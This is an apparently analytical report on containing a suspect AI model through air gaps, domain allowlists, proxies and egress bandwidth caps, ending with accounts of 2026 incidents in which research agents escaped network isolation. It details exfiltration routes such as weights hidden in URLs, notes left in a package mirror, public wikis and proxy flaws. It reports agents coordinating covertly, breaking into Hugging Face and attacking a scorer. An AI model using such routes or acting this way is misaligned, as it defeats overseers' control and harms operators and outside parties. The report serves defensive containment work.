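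Users of an air-gapped model get current information only when somebody brings it in. They also wait longer for improvements, because physical air gaps take considerable effort to update, as IBM notes, and a new version of a model is a very large file that has to pass the site's checks. An agent that needs a library or a web page during a job has to stop and ask a person for it.

These installations are weaker evidence about containment, because their owners want to keep secrets from outsiders and trust the model enough to let many people read its answers and act on them. A suspect model would need far fewer readers and much closer review. The developer also can't monitor the model, since no logs reach it over a network. If the developer began to suspect a model already installed at such a site, it could not pause the model remotely and would have to ask the customer to do it.

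## Lists of permitted domains

An allowlist leaves a few destinations open, which spares an agent most of the waiting that an air gap causes. But it also gives the model a live connection to the outside, so the developer has to trust the sites on the list and the software that enforces it.

### How the proxy enforces a list

The sandbox begins with no route to the network. On Linux, Anthropic runs the sandboxed commands of Claude Code, its coding agent, in a separate network with no connection to the real one. On a Mac, the operating system blocks every connection except the one to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. When the agent installs a library, the installer sends its request to the proxy, which checks the destination's domain name against the list. If the name is there, the proxy opens the connection and relays the data. If not, it refuses the request or holds it until somebody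 decides. Software that can't use a proxy, such as most database programs, can't connect even to a permitted site.

The form of an entry determines which domains it permits. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a plain entry matches only that exact name, an entry with a wildcard matches every subdomain, and a lone asterisk matches any public site. If two rules conflict, the one that forbids access takes precedence.

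To connect to a site by name, a program must first get the site's numerical address from a name server, a step called DNS lookup. The server may forward the query across the internet. The lookup is itself an outgoing connection, and the name in the query can carry data, so a list applied only to web traffic doesn't cover lookups. Anthropic's proxy normally does the lookup itself, and only after confirming that the list permits the name.

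The last step is to record the result. When the firewall for GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, the page where programmers review a proposed change. For a developer with a suspect model, this record may be as useful as the block itself, since an attempt to reach an odd destination is evidence about the model. The developer should also record the requests that the proxy allows, because any message that gets out will be among them.

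### What coding agents allow by default

OpenAI and Anthropic built these controls mainly to guard against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file trick a model into doing something its user didn't ask for, such as sending out a password. The proxy works the same way whether an outsider has tricked the model or the model has aims of its own, but the default settings are meant for a model the user broadly trusts.

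The table gives the defaults for Codex as of mid-2026 and for Claude Code as of October and November 2026.

| Product | Default network access | Standard list | What the list doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex in the cloud | Off once setup ends | A choice of an empty list, about 70 common domains, or every site | Setup scripts, which have full access |
| Codex on a user's computer | Off | Empty until the user adds sites | Web search and connectors to other services |
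| Claude Code in the cloud | On, for listed sites only | Well over 100 entries | GitHub, connectors, and sites for which the user has stored a key |
| Claude Code on a user's computer | Sandbox off, so no list applies | Empty once the sandbox is on; the user approves new sites | Web tools, connectors and some helper programs |

If a user opens the network for Codex on their own computer without also turning on the proxy, the agent's commands can reach any site. In the cloud version, OpenAI removes passwords and keys after setup, before the agent starts work.

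Anthropic's new cloud environments start with a list of permitted domains that lets the agent install most software. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, from July 2026, lists npm and PyPI, the main public sources of JavaScript and Python packages, along with sites that host code, Linux distributions, monitoring services and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Some entries use wildcards that cover large parts of Amazon's and Google's clouds, where any customer can rent storage. This breadth is convenient for engineers who want to install a library, but it also lets the agent contact a great many of Amazon's customers.

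Some defaults on a user's own computer would be wrong for a suspect model. Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox can't start. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside, and the settings determine whether a person, a second model or nobody has to approve. An administrator can turn off both behaviours. Codex is stricter and refuses to run a command when the computer can't enforce the chosen policy, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

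### Permitted places, unknown purposes

A list of permitted domains limits which domains a model can reach, but not what it does there or who else can read what it leaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its domain rules "do not determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy".

GitHub, where anyone with an account can post, is on both companies' standard lists. A proxy can't distinguish downloading code there from publishing it unless it decrypts the traffic, which Anthropic's proxy doesn't do by default. Anthropic warns that permitting a site as broad as GitHub can create ways for data to leave. The OpenAI model that published its benchmark results on GitHub first had to find a weakness in its sandbox. It might not have needed one if GitHub had been on its list and it had had a working login. An outsider can also reply to a model through GitHub by posting something that the model later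 reads.

Blocking uploads helps, but a request to read a page still sends out the page's address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an address can contain private text, such as an email address or a document's title, and that websites commonly log the addresses people request. An agent may make the request in the background, for example when it loads an image, so the user may never notice.

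In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of leak works. They gave a small open model some sensitive data and asked it to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions to send the data out. The attack succeeded in about 89% of 480 runs, and 95% of the successful attacks passed checks that looked only at the model's final answer. When the attack split the data over several requests, a measure of the leakage in any single request fell by 73%. A proxy that inspects requests one at a time could therefore miss most of the leaked data.

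Defences in the prompt gave limited protection in these tests, while allowlists and checks on redirects did considerably better. This is moderately good evidence for refusing unknown sites, but weaker evidence about permitted ones, because the data went to a server the attacker controlled, which an allowlist would normally block. Lan and colleagues also tested only one model, which had 7 billion parameters, and used simple attacks. A suspect model could send data out without hidden instructions, but somebody would have to receive it, and on a permitted site that is usually a person who can read the site's logs.

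Codex blocks private addresses by default, even when the name is on the list. A user therefore has to make a specific exception for an internal package mirror, even though it looks like the safest possible entry because the company owns it. Claude Code will contact an internal server once its name is on the list. In both cases, the proxy detects only an ordinary connection to a permitted machine.

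A package mirror on the list has its own internet connection if it fetches missing packages from public sites, and OpenAI's models got out through a flaw in such a mirror in July 2026. Even if a mirror has no flaw, instances that can write to it can use it to pass notes to each other. Removing the mirror from the list would prevent this, but it would also stop them from installing software. A developer can instead make the mirror refuse uploads and serve only packages that staff have loaded beforehand. The agent then has to stop whenever it needs a package that nobody expected.

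### Narrower permissions and what they cost

The simplest restriction is to allow an agent only requests that read data, which is an option in the cloud version of Codex. Under this rule, the agent can't publish code, post a comment or submit a form. It also can't use services that require even harmless queries to be sent as uploads.

To enforce such a rule on encrypted traffic, a proxy has to decrypt each request, inspect it and encrypt it again. Software in the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate in place of the website's, but some programs reject it. Decryption also makes the proxy more sensitive, because passwords and private code pass through it in readable form. Decryption is usually still worthwhile with a suspect model, because without it the developer knows which sites the model contacted but not what it sent them.

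A list made for one task gives a model fewer places to send data. The engineer's agent might need only the site that hosts the library and the site with its documentation. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains can take some trial and error. If a needed site is missing, the work stops until somebody adds it.

Claude Code can narrow its lists further. In one of its modes, the model lists the sites a command needs, a second model reviews the command and the list together, and the permission ends when the command does. This saves the user many interruptions. The obvious weakness with a suspect model is that it proposes its own exceptions and may be able to persuade the second model to approve them. If a developer fixes the list in advance, Claude Code refuses any such additions.

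Separate credentials limit what an instance can do at a site it is allowed to reach. In Anthropic's cloud environments, a session holds only a restricted credential for GitHub. A dedicated proxy checks this credential and replaces it with the user's real one after the request has left the session. Requests to GitHub's programming interface work only for the repositories (project folders) the user has attached to that session. If every instance has its own credential, the developer can also see which instance wrote what, and can revoke one instance's credential without stopping the others.

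As a result, according to Anthropic, the agent can't delete branches, which are parallel versions of a project, or download an archive of a public repository that the user hasn't attached. Some of GitHub's own commands for handling issues and pull requests also fail. In July the proxy accepted new code only on the session's working branch, but by November it no longer limited which branches a session could update, which makes the agent more useful but loosens the boundary. If an attached repository is public, anyone can read what the model writes there.

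A user can store a key for another service with Anthropic, whose proxy adds it to requests after they leave the session, so the model never sees it. But every session in the same environment shares the key, so it doesn't separate one instance from another. Storing a key also opens the site it belongs to, even if the list would otherwise block that site. A developer who reviews only the list wouldn't know that the site is reachable.

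### Fetching only addresses that are already public

OpenAI developed another rule for agents that browse the web, where a list of a few dozen sites would be useless. It gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. Many respectable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first address may not show where the request ends up. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

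OpenAI's rule checks the complete address instead of the site. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web pages and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When an agent wants to open an address automatically, the system checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's index. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything from it. If the address is not in the index, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and lets them decide whether to open it. OpenAI uses the same mechanism in Atlas, its web browser, and in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks.

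This handles read requests far better than an allowlist does, because the model can no longer put its own words into an address. However, the agent can't automatically open a page published an hour ago, a page behind a login or the results of an unusual search. OpenAI's option of asking the user also makes less sense for a suspect model, which may be working unattended or may have persuaded the user to agree. A developer would do better to refuse every unmatched address.

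The model could still leak information slowly through its choice of which public pages to open. A choice among a million pages conveys about 20 bits, so a ten-kilobyte message would take roughly 4,000 page visits, and someone would have to observe those visits to receive it. The rule applies only to addresses that an agent fetches, not to text that it posts through another tool, and OpenAI doesn't claim that the rule makes the pages trustworthy.

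By default, web search in Codex avoids even this small leak to outside sites because it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, without contacting the live site. The drawback is that the agent gets older pages. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ordinary ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests that could carry private data. The programmer Willison, in *OpenAI Help* (2026), welcomed it and quoted OpenAI's caveat that hidden instructions can still reach the model through stored pages and uploaded files. An outsider could therefore still get instructions to a suspect model even when its outgoing requests are restricted.

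### Weights, messages and the proxy itself

How much a list hinders self-exfiltration depends on what it permits. If it includes rented cloud storage and allows uploads, a model that has gained access to its weights and has an account there could simply upload them. If the list allows only reading, the model would have to encode the weights in the web addresses it requests. At 2,000 characters per address, a one-terabyte model would need well over half a billion requests, which a developer should notice even without monitoring closely. A short, read-only list is therefore a serious obstacle to moving weights, especially when combined with a limit on the volume of outgoing data.

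The same list does little to prevent outside coordination. Ten kilobytes of text would fit into about half a dozen addresses of that length, or into a single post on a site that accepts posts, and the traffic would look like normal work. A list can block sites where the model's intended reader is waiting, and the known-public-address rule can stop the model from putting its own text in the address, but the model can still send a message through any permitted site that accepts text from it.

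Both protections disappear if the proxy has a flaw, because the proxy is the one machine with a connection on each side. Comparing names is not enough, because a name can point to a harmless address when the proxy checks it and to another when the connection opens. OpenAI's check for this in Codex reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and OpenAI advises users who expect hostile name servers to also enforce limits at a lower layer of the network. OpenAI's DNS filtering failed in 2026. Before version 2.1.284 of Claude Code, Anthropic's proxy connected to whatever address a permitted name pointed to, including addresses on the user's machine. Anthropic warns that a program in the sandbox may be able to misstate its destination, since the proxy relies on the name the program supplies.

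A second barrier on separate equipment, such as a firewall that lets the proxy contact only a few addresses, would limit the damage from such a flaw. Large sites change their addresses often, so staff would have to keep updating the firewall's rules or accept that some permitted sites will stop working.

The developer also has to test the boundary. Anthropic suggests that users check Claude Code's sandbox by asking Claude to run a few commands that ought to fail. That is a sensible test of the settings when the model is trustworthy, but a suspect model could decline to run the commands or report a failure that didn't happen. The developer should therefore run the test with separate software and read the result from the proxy's log.

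## Caps on outgoing bandwidth

An egress cap is simpler to enforce than an allowlist, because a device only has to count bytes, while a proxy has to identify every destination correctly. If the cap leaves little room for anything but the model's text, copying out the much larger weights can take longer than anyone would wait, even if an intruder or the model itself has taken over every server inside the network.

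### How long a copy would take

The number of days needed to copy a model out is

T = N × b / (8 × f × C)

N is the number of parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, and b is the number of bits each one takes up after compression. Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. C is the cap in bytes per day, and f is the share of the permitted traffic that the escape can use. If f is 1, the weights take up all of the permitted traffic.

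Suppose a model has one trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each, so its weights take up one terabyte. Its developer has restricted it to internal use and lets it send out about a billion tokens a day. At two bytes per token, that requires a cap of 2 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights out then takes 500 days even if f is 1. If someone first compresses them to 1 bit per parameter, it takes about 62 days.

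If the same model serves the public and sends out a trillion tokens a day, the cap can't be much lower than 2 terabytes a day. Copying out the weights could then take half a day.

| Use of the model | Cap per day | Time to copy at 8 bits | Time to copy at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred researchers read its answers | 100 megabytes | 27 years | 3.4 years |
| Restricted internal work, a billion tokens a day | 2 gigabytes | 500 days | 62 days |
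| Public service, a trillion tokens a day | 2 terabytes | 12 hours | 1.5 hours |

The lowest cap is less restrictive than it looks, because a hundred people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours get through only about 75 megabytes of text. RAND's limit of 50 gigabytes a month for data leaving an isolated network is about 1.7 gigabytes a day, close to the cap for restricted internal work.

A cap therefore works far better for a suspect model with restricted access than for a popular product. A developer that keeps selling access to the model has to let out about as much data as the weights contain every day or so. If it withdraws the model from customers, it can set the cap a thousand times lower and its staff can still get the answers they need.

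### Greenblatt's proposal

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2024) hoped that even a commercial service could work under a useful cap. He compared the size of the weights with all the data a model sends out over its lifetime, not with one day's traffic.

Greenblatt argued that a company expecting to run its best model on vastly more text than it had used in training would usually do better to put more computing into training a better model. The text a model handles in use should therefore be within a factor of ten to a hundred of its training text, which contains about 20 tokens per parameter under a common rule for efficient training. Most of the tokens a model handles in use are input, which never has to leave the data centre. Greenblatt concluded that the outgoing total would probably be no more than a few factors of ten larger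 than the weights, and might be close to their size.

Compression was meant to close the remaining gap. In Greenblatt's design, an inner data centre holds the strong model and an outer one deals with users. Both hold a copy of a weaker model, trained to imitate the strong one, whose loss the company could tolerate. When the strong model writes an answer, the inner centre uses the weak model to predict each token and sends only the information needed to correct its predictions. The outer centre runs the same weak model and rebuilds the full answer. A token that the weak model confidently predicts takes almost no bandwidth to send.

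Greenblatt imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights writing a short book for each of the world's 8 billion people, about 800 trillion tokens in total. Uncompressed, at two bytes per token, the books would take up 1,600 terabytes. Compressed to 1 bit per token, they would be as large as the weights, and at an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, they would be a tenth of that size, or 10 terabytes. In a small experiment for the post, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token, but the results suggested that reaching 0.1 would take further measures.

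Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could get the weights out without a physical break-in. He gave compression and upload limits about a 60% chance of being a useful defence without such a guarantee. He said he was not a security expert. A later commenter on his post found the strategy somewhat less compelling because companies, and OpenAI in particular, had begun to favour smaller models. A smaller model has fewer bytes to steal and is cheap enough to run more often, and both changes reduce the size of the weights relative to legitimate output. The commenter added that companies can partly offset this by not sending users the model's written reasoning.

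Greenblatt also sketched how to enforce the limit. People, power and data cables would all enter the building at one guarded point. Several independently built devices would each count the outgoing bytes and show the total on an attached screen. They would have no network connection that an intruder could use to alter the total. Even if every counter failed, the cable would be too slow to carry the weights out quickly.

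### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 limit

Anthropic adopted a version of the idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the computing environments that hold the weights. If the volume of outgoing traffic looks like an attempt to take the weights, Anthropic's security systems can block it. The controls were among more than 100 new security measures. Other security-conscious companies already used many of these measures, but Anthropic singled out the egress controls as more unusual and experimental.

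Anthropic's limits were not yet low, but it expected eventually to get them low enough that copying out the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an intruder who had compromised much of its other security. It gave no figure for the current limit or the target, so an outsider can't calculate T. To set any limit, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which immediately helped it detect and respond to intrusions. It also saw the controls as preparation in case it one day had to keep the weights on air-gapped networks.

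Anthropic designed the safeguards to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. They did not cover state hackers who target the company specifically, or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. A suspect model runs on those systems, so it is more like the insiders Anthropic excluded than the thieves it planned for. A byte counter works the same way whoever sends the data, but the defences protecting the counter might not stop a suspect model.

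According to a reader's comment on a 2026 post about text compression, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report discusses securing "multi-terabyte model weights". Under a cap of 2 gigabytes a day, each terabyte would take 500 days to send out. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote two papers on making such caps more effective, one on checking a model's outputs and one on compressing them.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues moves the limit into hardware, at the boundary of the enclaves that hold the weights. A company would also monitor traffic and look for hidden data, but the hardware limit is supposed to hold even if nobody notices an attempt to send the weights out. Each company has to choose its own limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and the draft lists the right thresholds as an open question.

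Thiergart and colleagues also say that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the company needs other controls. The company can keep those outputs small by moving systems that exchange a lot of data with the model into the enclave. Greenblatt suggested something similar for researchers, who would work on servers next to the data centre under their own upload limit. Internal research on a suspect model could meet the condition this way, but a popular chatbot probably couldn't.

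With a low cap, the chips running a suspect model could also hardly contribute to a training run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose low bandwidth as a way for countries to check that a data centre is not secretly training a large model. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together.

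### How much text leaves, and how small it can get

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates daily outgoing traffic and the size of a leading model at about one terabyte each. With a cap alone, sending out the model's weights would then take about a day. The traffic figure is a rough estimate based on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg assumed that half of these were output and that OpenAI produced about four times as much.

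A reader used figures published by Google and OpenAI to estimate that a data centre outputs 1 to 10 terabytes per day and that a model's weights take up 1 to 10 terabytes. Rinberg largely agreed. The reader also cited Elon Musk's statements that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion, so not every developer has moved to smaller models. Both estimates put a day's traffic and the weights at about the same size, but a cap on a popular product is useful only if the weights are much larger than a day's traffic.

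Spreading the traffic over ten data centres lets each have a lower cap, but this helps only if the attacker is confined to one of them. If instances in all ten each send a different tenth of the weights, sending the full set takes no longer than it would from a single large site.

Lossless compression would save an attacker only 15–22%, according to Cloudflare's *Unweight*. But Brown and colleagues found that an attacker who accepts some damage to the model could shrink the weights 16 to 100 times, which would divide T by the same factor and turn months into days. Shrinking 16-bit weights a hundredfold would allow the restricted trillion-parameter model to be copied out in 10 days. The top of that range is an extrapolation, and Brown and colleagues ran full tests only on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one lost 22 points on a general knowledge test at about tenfold compression.

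The developer can compress the model's answers too. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. The table combines their results with Rinberg's estimates of how long it would take to send out a one-terabyte model if customers generated a terabyte of text a day.

| What leaves the data centre | Size relative to the full answer | Days to copy out the weights |
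|---|---|---|
| The full answer | 1 | 1 |
| The answer, compressed with a general language model | 0.18 | 5 |
| The answer, compressed with a model adapted to its topic | 0.09 to 0.10 | 10 |
| A short rewrite of the answer, compressed | 0.03 to 0.04 | 20 |
| Ten yes-or-no replies | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 250, if it always worked |

Compressing the answer without changing it works much as Greenblatt proposed. The researchers improved the results by training small add-ons for topics such as code, fiction and business, and choosing one based on the user's question. They tested this on real conversations with chatbots, which is fairly good evidence that the tenfold gain applies to ordinary chat. The results for short rewrites and yes-or-no replies come from tests with clear right answers, mainly in mathematics, science and coding, so they may not apply to advice or essays.

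The method with ten replies resembles the game Twenty Questions. A weak model attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt. The strong model answers them, and the weak model revises its solution. The inner data centre can run the same weak model to generate the same questions, so only the ten bits of answers have to cross the boundary. On standard tests, the weak model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had failed but the strong model could solve. On harder tests, it solved 7% to 38%.

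These figures overstate how well the method works, because the strong model had the correct solution when it answered. On one set of school mathematics problems, the weak model recovered 23% with the strong model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from the weak model checking its own work.

For a suspect model, though, this arrangement has an advantage over an ordinary cap, because a trusted weak model writes everything that leaves and the suspect model contributes only ten bits per problem. To send a ten-kilobyte message through its replies, the suspect model would need about 8,000 problems, and about half its replies would probably be wrong. But the method recovers least on the hardest problems, which are the main reason to keep a strong model running.

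Compression can also fail in practice because the computers on both sides of the boundary have to make exactly the same predictions. Tiny numerical differences between the machines can make a losslessly compressed answer unreadable.

### Reducing the share an escape can use

One reader objected to Rinberg's one-day estimate because it assumes that the attacker uses the entire connection. Every customer request would then fail for 24 hours, and somebody would surely notice. The objection is fair, so f is normally well below 1 in a long escape. But a company has to set its cap above average traffic to handle busy periods, so an attacker could use the spare capacity at quiet times without disturbing customers.

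An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed for longer could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. Rinberg and colleagues designed their 2025 method to detect this by recomputing answers. The company logs every question and answer, along with the seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes as it writes. A separate server picks some of these records at random and reruns the same model on the questions with the same seed. The results can still differ slightly because chips round numbers in different ways, so the server calculates how likely each token would be if nothing were hidden in the answer and flags those that are too unlikely.

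The researchers tested this on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an attacker who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the information in the answers, which puts f below 0.005 in the formula. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

This result assumes that the checking server and the logs are secure, that the attacker can't predict which answers the server will check, and that data can leave only through answers. The method also doesn't catch a suspect model that deliberately writes out its own weights, though the model would need a tool that can read the weights file. The check is therefore much stronger when the model's sandbox has no link to the machines that store the weights.

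A filter for strange text would help with the remaining gap. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) suggested having a small language model measure how predictable the outgoing text is. Encoded weights would look like gibberish and score as unpredictable, and the small model would need very little compute. Rinberg and colleagues later pointed out that a skilled attacker can hide data in text that still reads naturally. The filter also has to examine the answers before the company compresses them, since well-compressed text looks random too.

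### Time for people to respond

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of exfiltration. Fast exfiltration finishes before a person can step in, for example because 10,000 servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the weights. Intermediate exfiltration takes days or weeks, so the security team has a chance to find and stop it. Slow exfiltration takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth stealing.

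A cap mainly serves to make fast exfiltration impossible. If the weights can leave in a few minutes, even a perfect alarm is useless, because the copy is already outside by the time somebody reads the alert. A cap guarantees a minimum delay that doesn't depend on the alarm. Stopping the transfer late is still worthwhile if, as Brown and colleagues assume, part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole.

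The delay is useful only if people are looking for the attack. Brown and colleagues calculate the chance that an attacker finishes unnoticed in T days as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection on any one day. They assume that a careful attacker can keep p at about 0.1%, which gives a 61% chance of success over 500 days. If the developer can raise p to 1%, the attacker's chance falls below 1%. Staff who already suspect a model should have a daily chance of detection above 0.1%, because they know which traffic to watch.

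OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much time people may need. After its monitoring alert of 27 June, OpenAI took more than three weeks to discover that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. A cap that delayed the weights' exit by 62 days would have left some time to act after that discovery, while a 10-day delay would have ended before it.

The argument that slow exfiltration hardly matters is more convincing when someone steals a model than when a suspect model copies itself out. A stolen model loses its commercial value when better ones appear, but an older model with hostile aims could still do harm. If T is long, the developer should use that time to investigate and decide what to do, rather than let the transfer continue.

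### What a cap does not stop

A cap of 2 gigabytes a day allows 200,000 messages of ten kilobytes each, and a cap of 100 megabytes still allows 10,000. Better compression weakens a cap further, and Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues warn that an adversary could use their methods to send more information per bit. If the sender and receiver have the same language model, the sender can leave out whatever the receiver's copy would predict. Ten kilobytes could then hold about ten times as much English as it would in plain text.

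Stolen passwords and the commands for controlling a hacked computer are even smaller and would not show up in a count of outgoing bytes. An intruder may not need to move the weights, as Greenblatt acknowledged, and could instead run the model unsupervised in the hacked data centre.

Images, sound and video require a much higher cap. Brown and colleagues estimated what an average user of a large AI service might receive in a day. The last column applies their other assumptions: a 1.8-trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits, 100 million users, and an attacker who controls 0.2% of the accounts and can use a tenth of what those accounts receive. It does not account for compression of the weights.

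| What each user receives in a day | Data compared with text alone | Time to copy out the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 1 | 16 years |
| The text and one image | 51 times | 118 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | About 1,000 times | 6 days |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | About 38,000 times | Under 4 hours |

Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound, so that only text has to leave the machines that hold its weights. For a suspect model, the simplest solution is to allow only text out. Researchers would then have to view its charts and screenshots inside the data centre or go without them.

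The cap also does little to protect small files. Some organisations adapt a public model with a private add-on. Rinberg's example is a 100-megabyte add-on at an organisation that sends out a gigabyte a day. Sending out the add-on could take as little as 2.4 hours, or about a day if the organisation compressed its normal traffic tenfold and lowered the cap to match.

Finally, the formula holds only if every byte leaving the building passes through the meter. Backup connections, remote maintenance links, storage shared with another site and disks carried out by hand may all bypass it. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do. The company also requires outside companies that host its models to have equivalent security. Its examples include code review, audit logs and restricted access but not egress limits,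 though the list may not be complete.

Confining a model to a single site and closing its other routes out is easier than doing the same for a product that runs in many data centres, but the developer still has to find every route. A forgotten maintenance link running at one gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office cable, could transfer a one-terabyte model out of the site in a little over two hours.

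## How network isolation failed at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep off the internet reached it. At OpenAI, they got out through a flaw in a package mirror and later through a gap in the filtering of name lookups. At Anthropic, the test environments had a live connection that nobody had noticed. A cap on outgoing bandwidth would have helped little in any of these cases, because the models mostly sent out short requests, passwords and small programs.

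### The package mirror at OpenAI

OpenAI intended most agents in its research environment to work alone, with no direct route to the internet. Its package mirror ran on Artifactory, a package manager made by JFrog, and could reach the internet to fetch packages. Many containers shared a login that let them both read and write files on the mirror.

The trouble began with tasks that the isolation had made impossible. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to make the mirror fetch them, and left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note in the mirror asking other agents to upload it. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes, and they soon began to write their own. The shared login let them do this without exploiting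 a software flaw.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left and found the first notes in the mirror | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in the mirror, and separately misused the web cache | An internal team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the mirror | Received an alert, investigated and let the test continue |
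| 4–7 July | Overloaded the mirror until it failed | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the mirror and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | No known response |
| 10 July | Found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed in public | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
| 19 July | Took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research machines | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |
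| 20 July | | Connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in |

Staff saw parts of the problem well before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen the message board in use in late May, but that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or understand its significance.

The alert of 27 June gave staff a clearer warning. Responders found that agents in a cybersecurity test were using the mirror to exchange messages and move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff still decided that the test did not need to stop. This may be because a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce signs of hacking, but the agents were meant to work alone, so messages between them were not part of the test.

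When the mirror failed on 4 July, responders found an administrator account that agents had created. They removed the shared login from new work, blocked the routes they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt mirror came online, agents were back on the internet. They had found another previously unknown flaw in the mirror and a second way to leave notes. The rebuild had wiped the old message board, but the research model behind most of this activity had been in training while that board existed and had probably already learned to look for such a channel.

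On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the machine beneath its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt as intended. The agent then got out through the mirror, a service that OpenAI had deliberately left open.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents used the exposed logins and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed nothing until 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and eleven days after the agents had regained internet access. The alert it received then concerned its own systems, not Hugging Face's. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's stores and took full control of one of its machines.

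The agents also communicated outside the mirror. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes agents leaving messages on a public German wiki in June and making a backup when its administrator began deleting their pages. OpenAI could switch off its own mirror, but it had no control over the wiki because someone else owned it.

OpenAI cut the research environment's access to the mirror on 20 July and later removed the mirror from the environment. High-risk work may now get web pages only from a cached service, and OpenAI has added controls to keep a compromised machine from changing its own network limits. Monitors now read the models' written reasoning during training and tests that involve tools. OpenAI already had such monitors in July but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security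 staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody acted on the alert on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

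### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed upload limits in 2024 and is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment, and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

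OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 of them found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined it.

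In an ExploitGym task, a model has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret text called a flag. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in, but they had read the test's published description and believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for answers. The attack did not raise the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the transcript check they expected.

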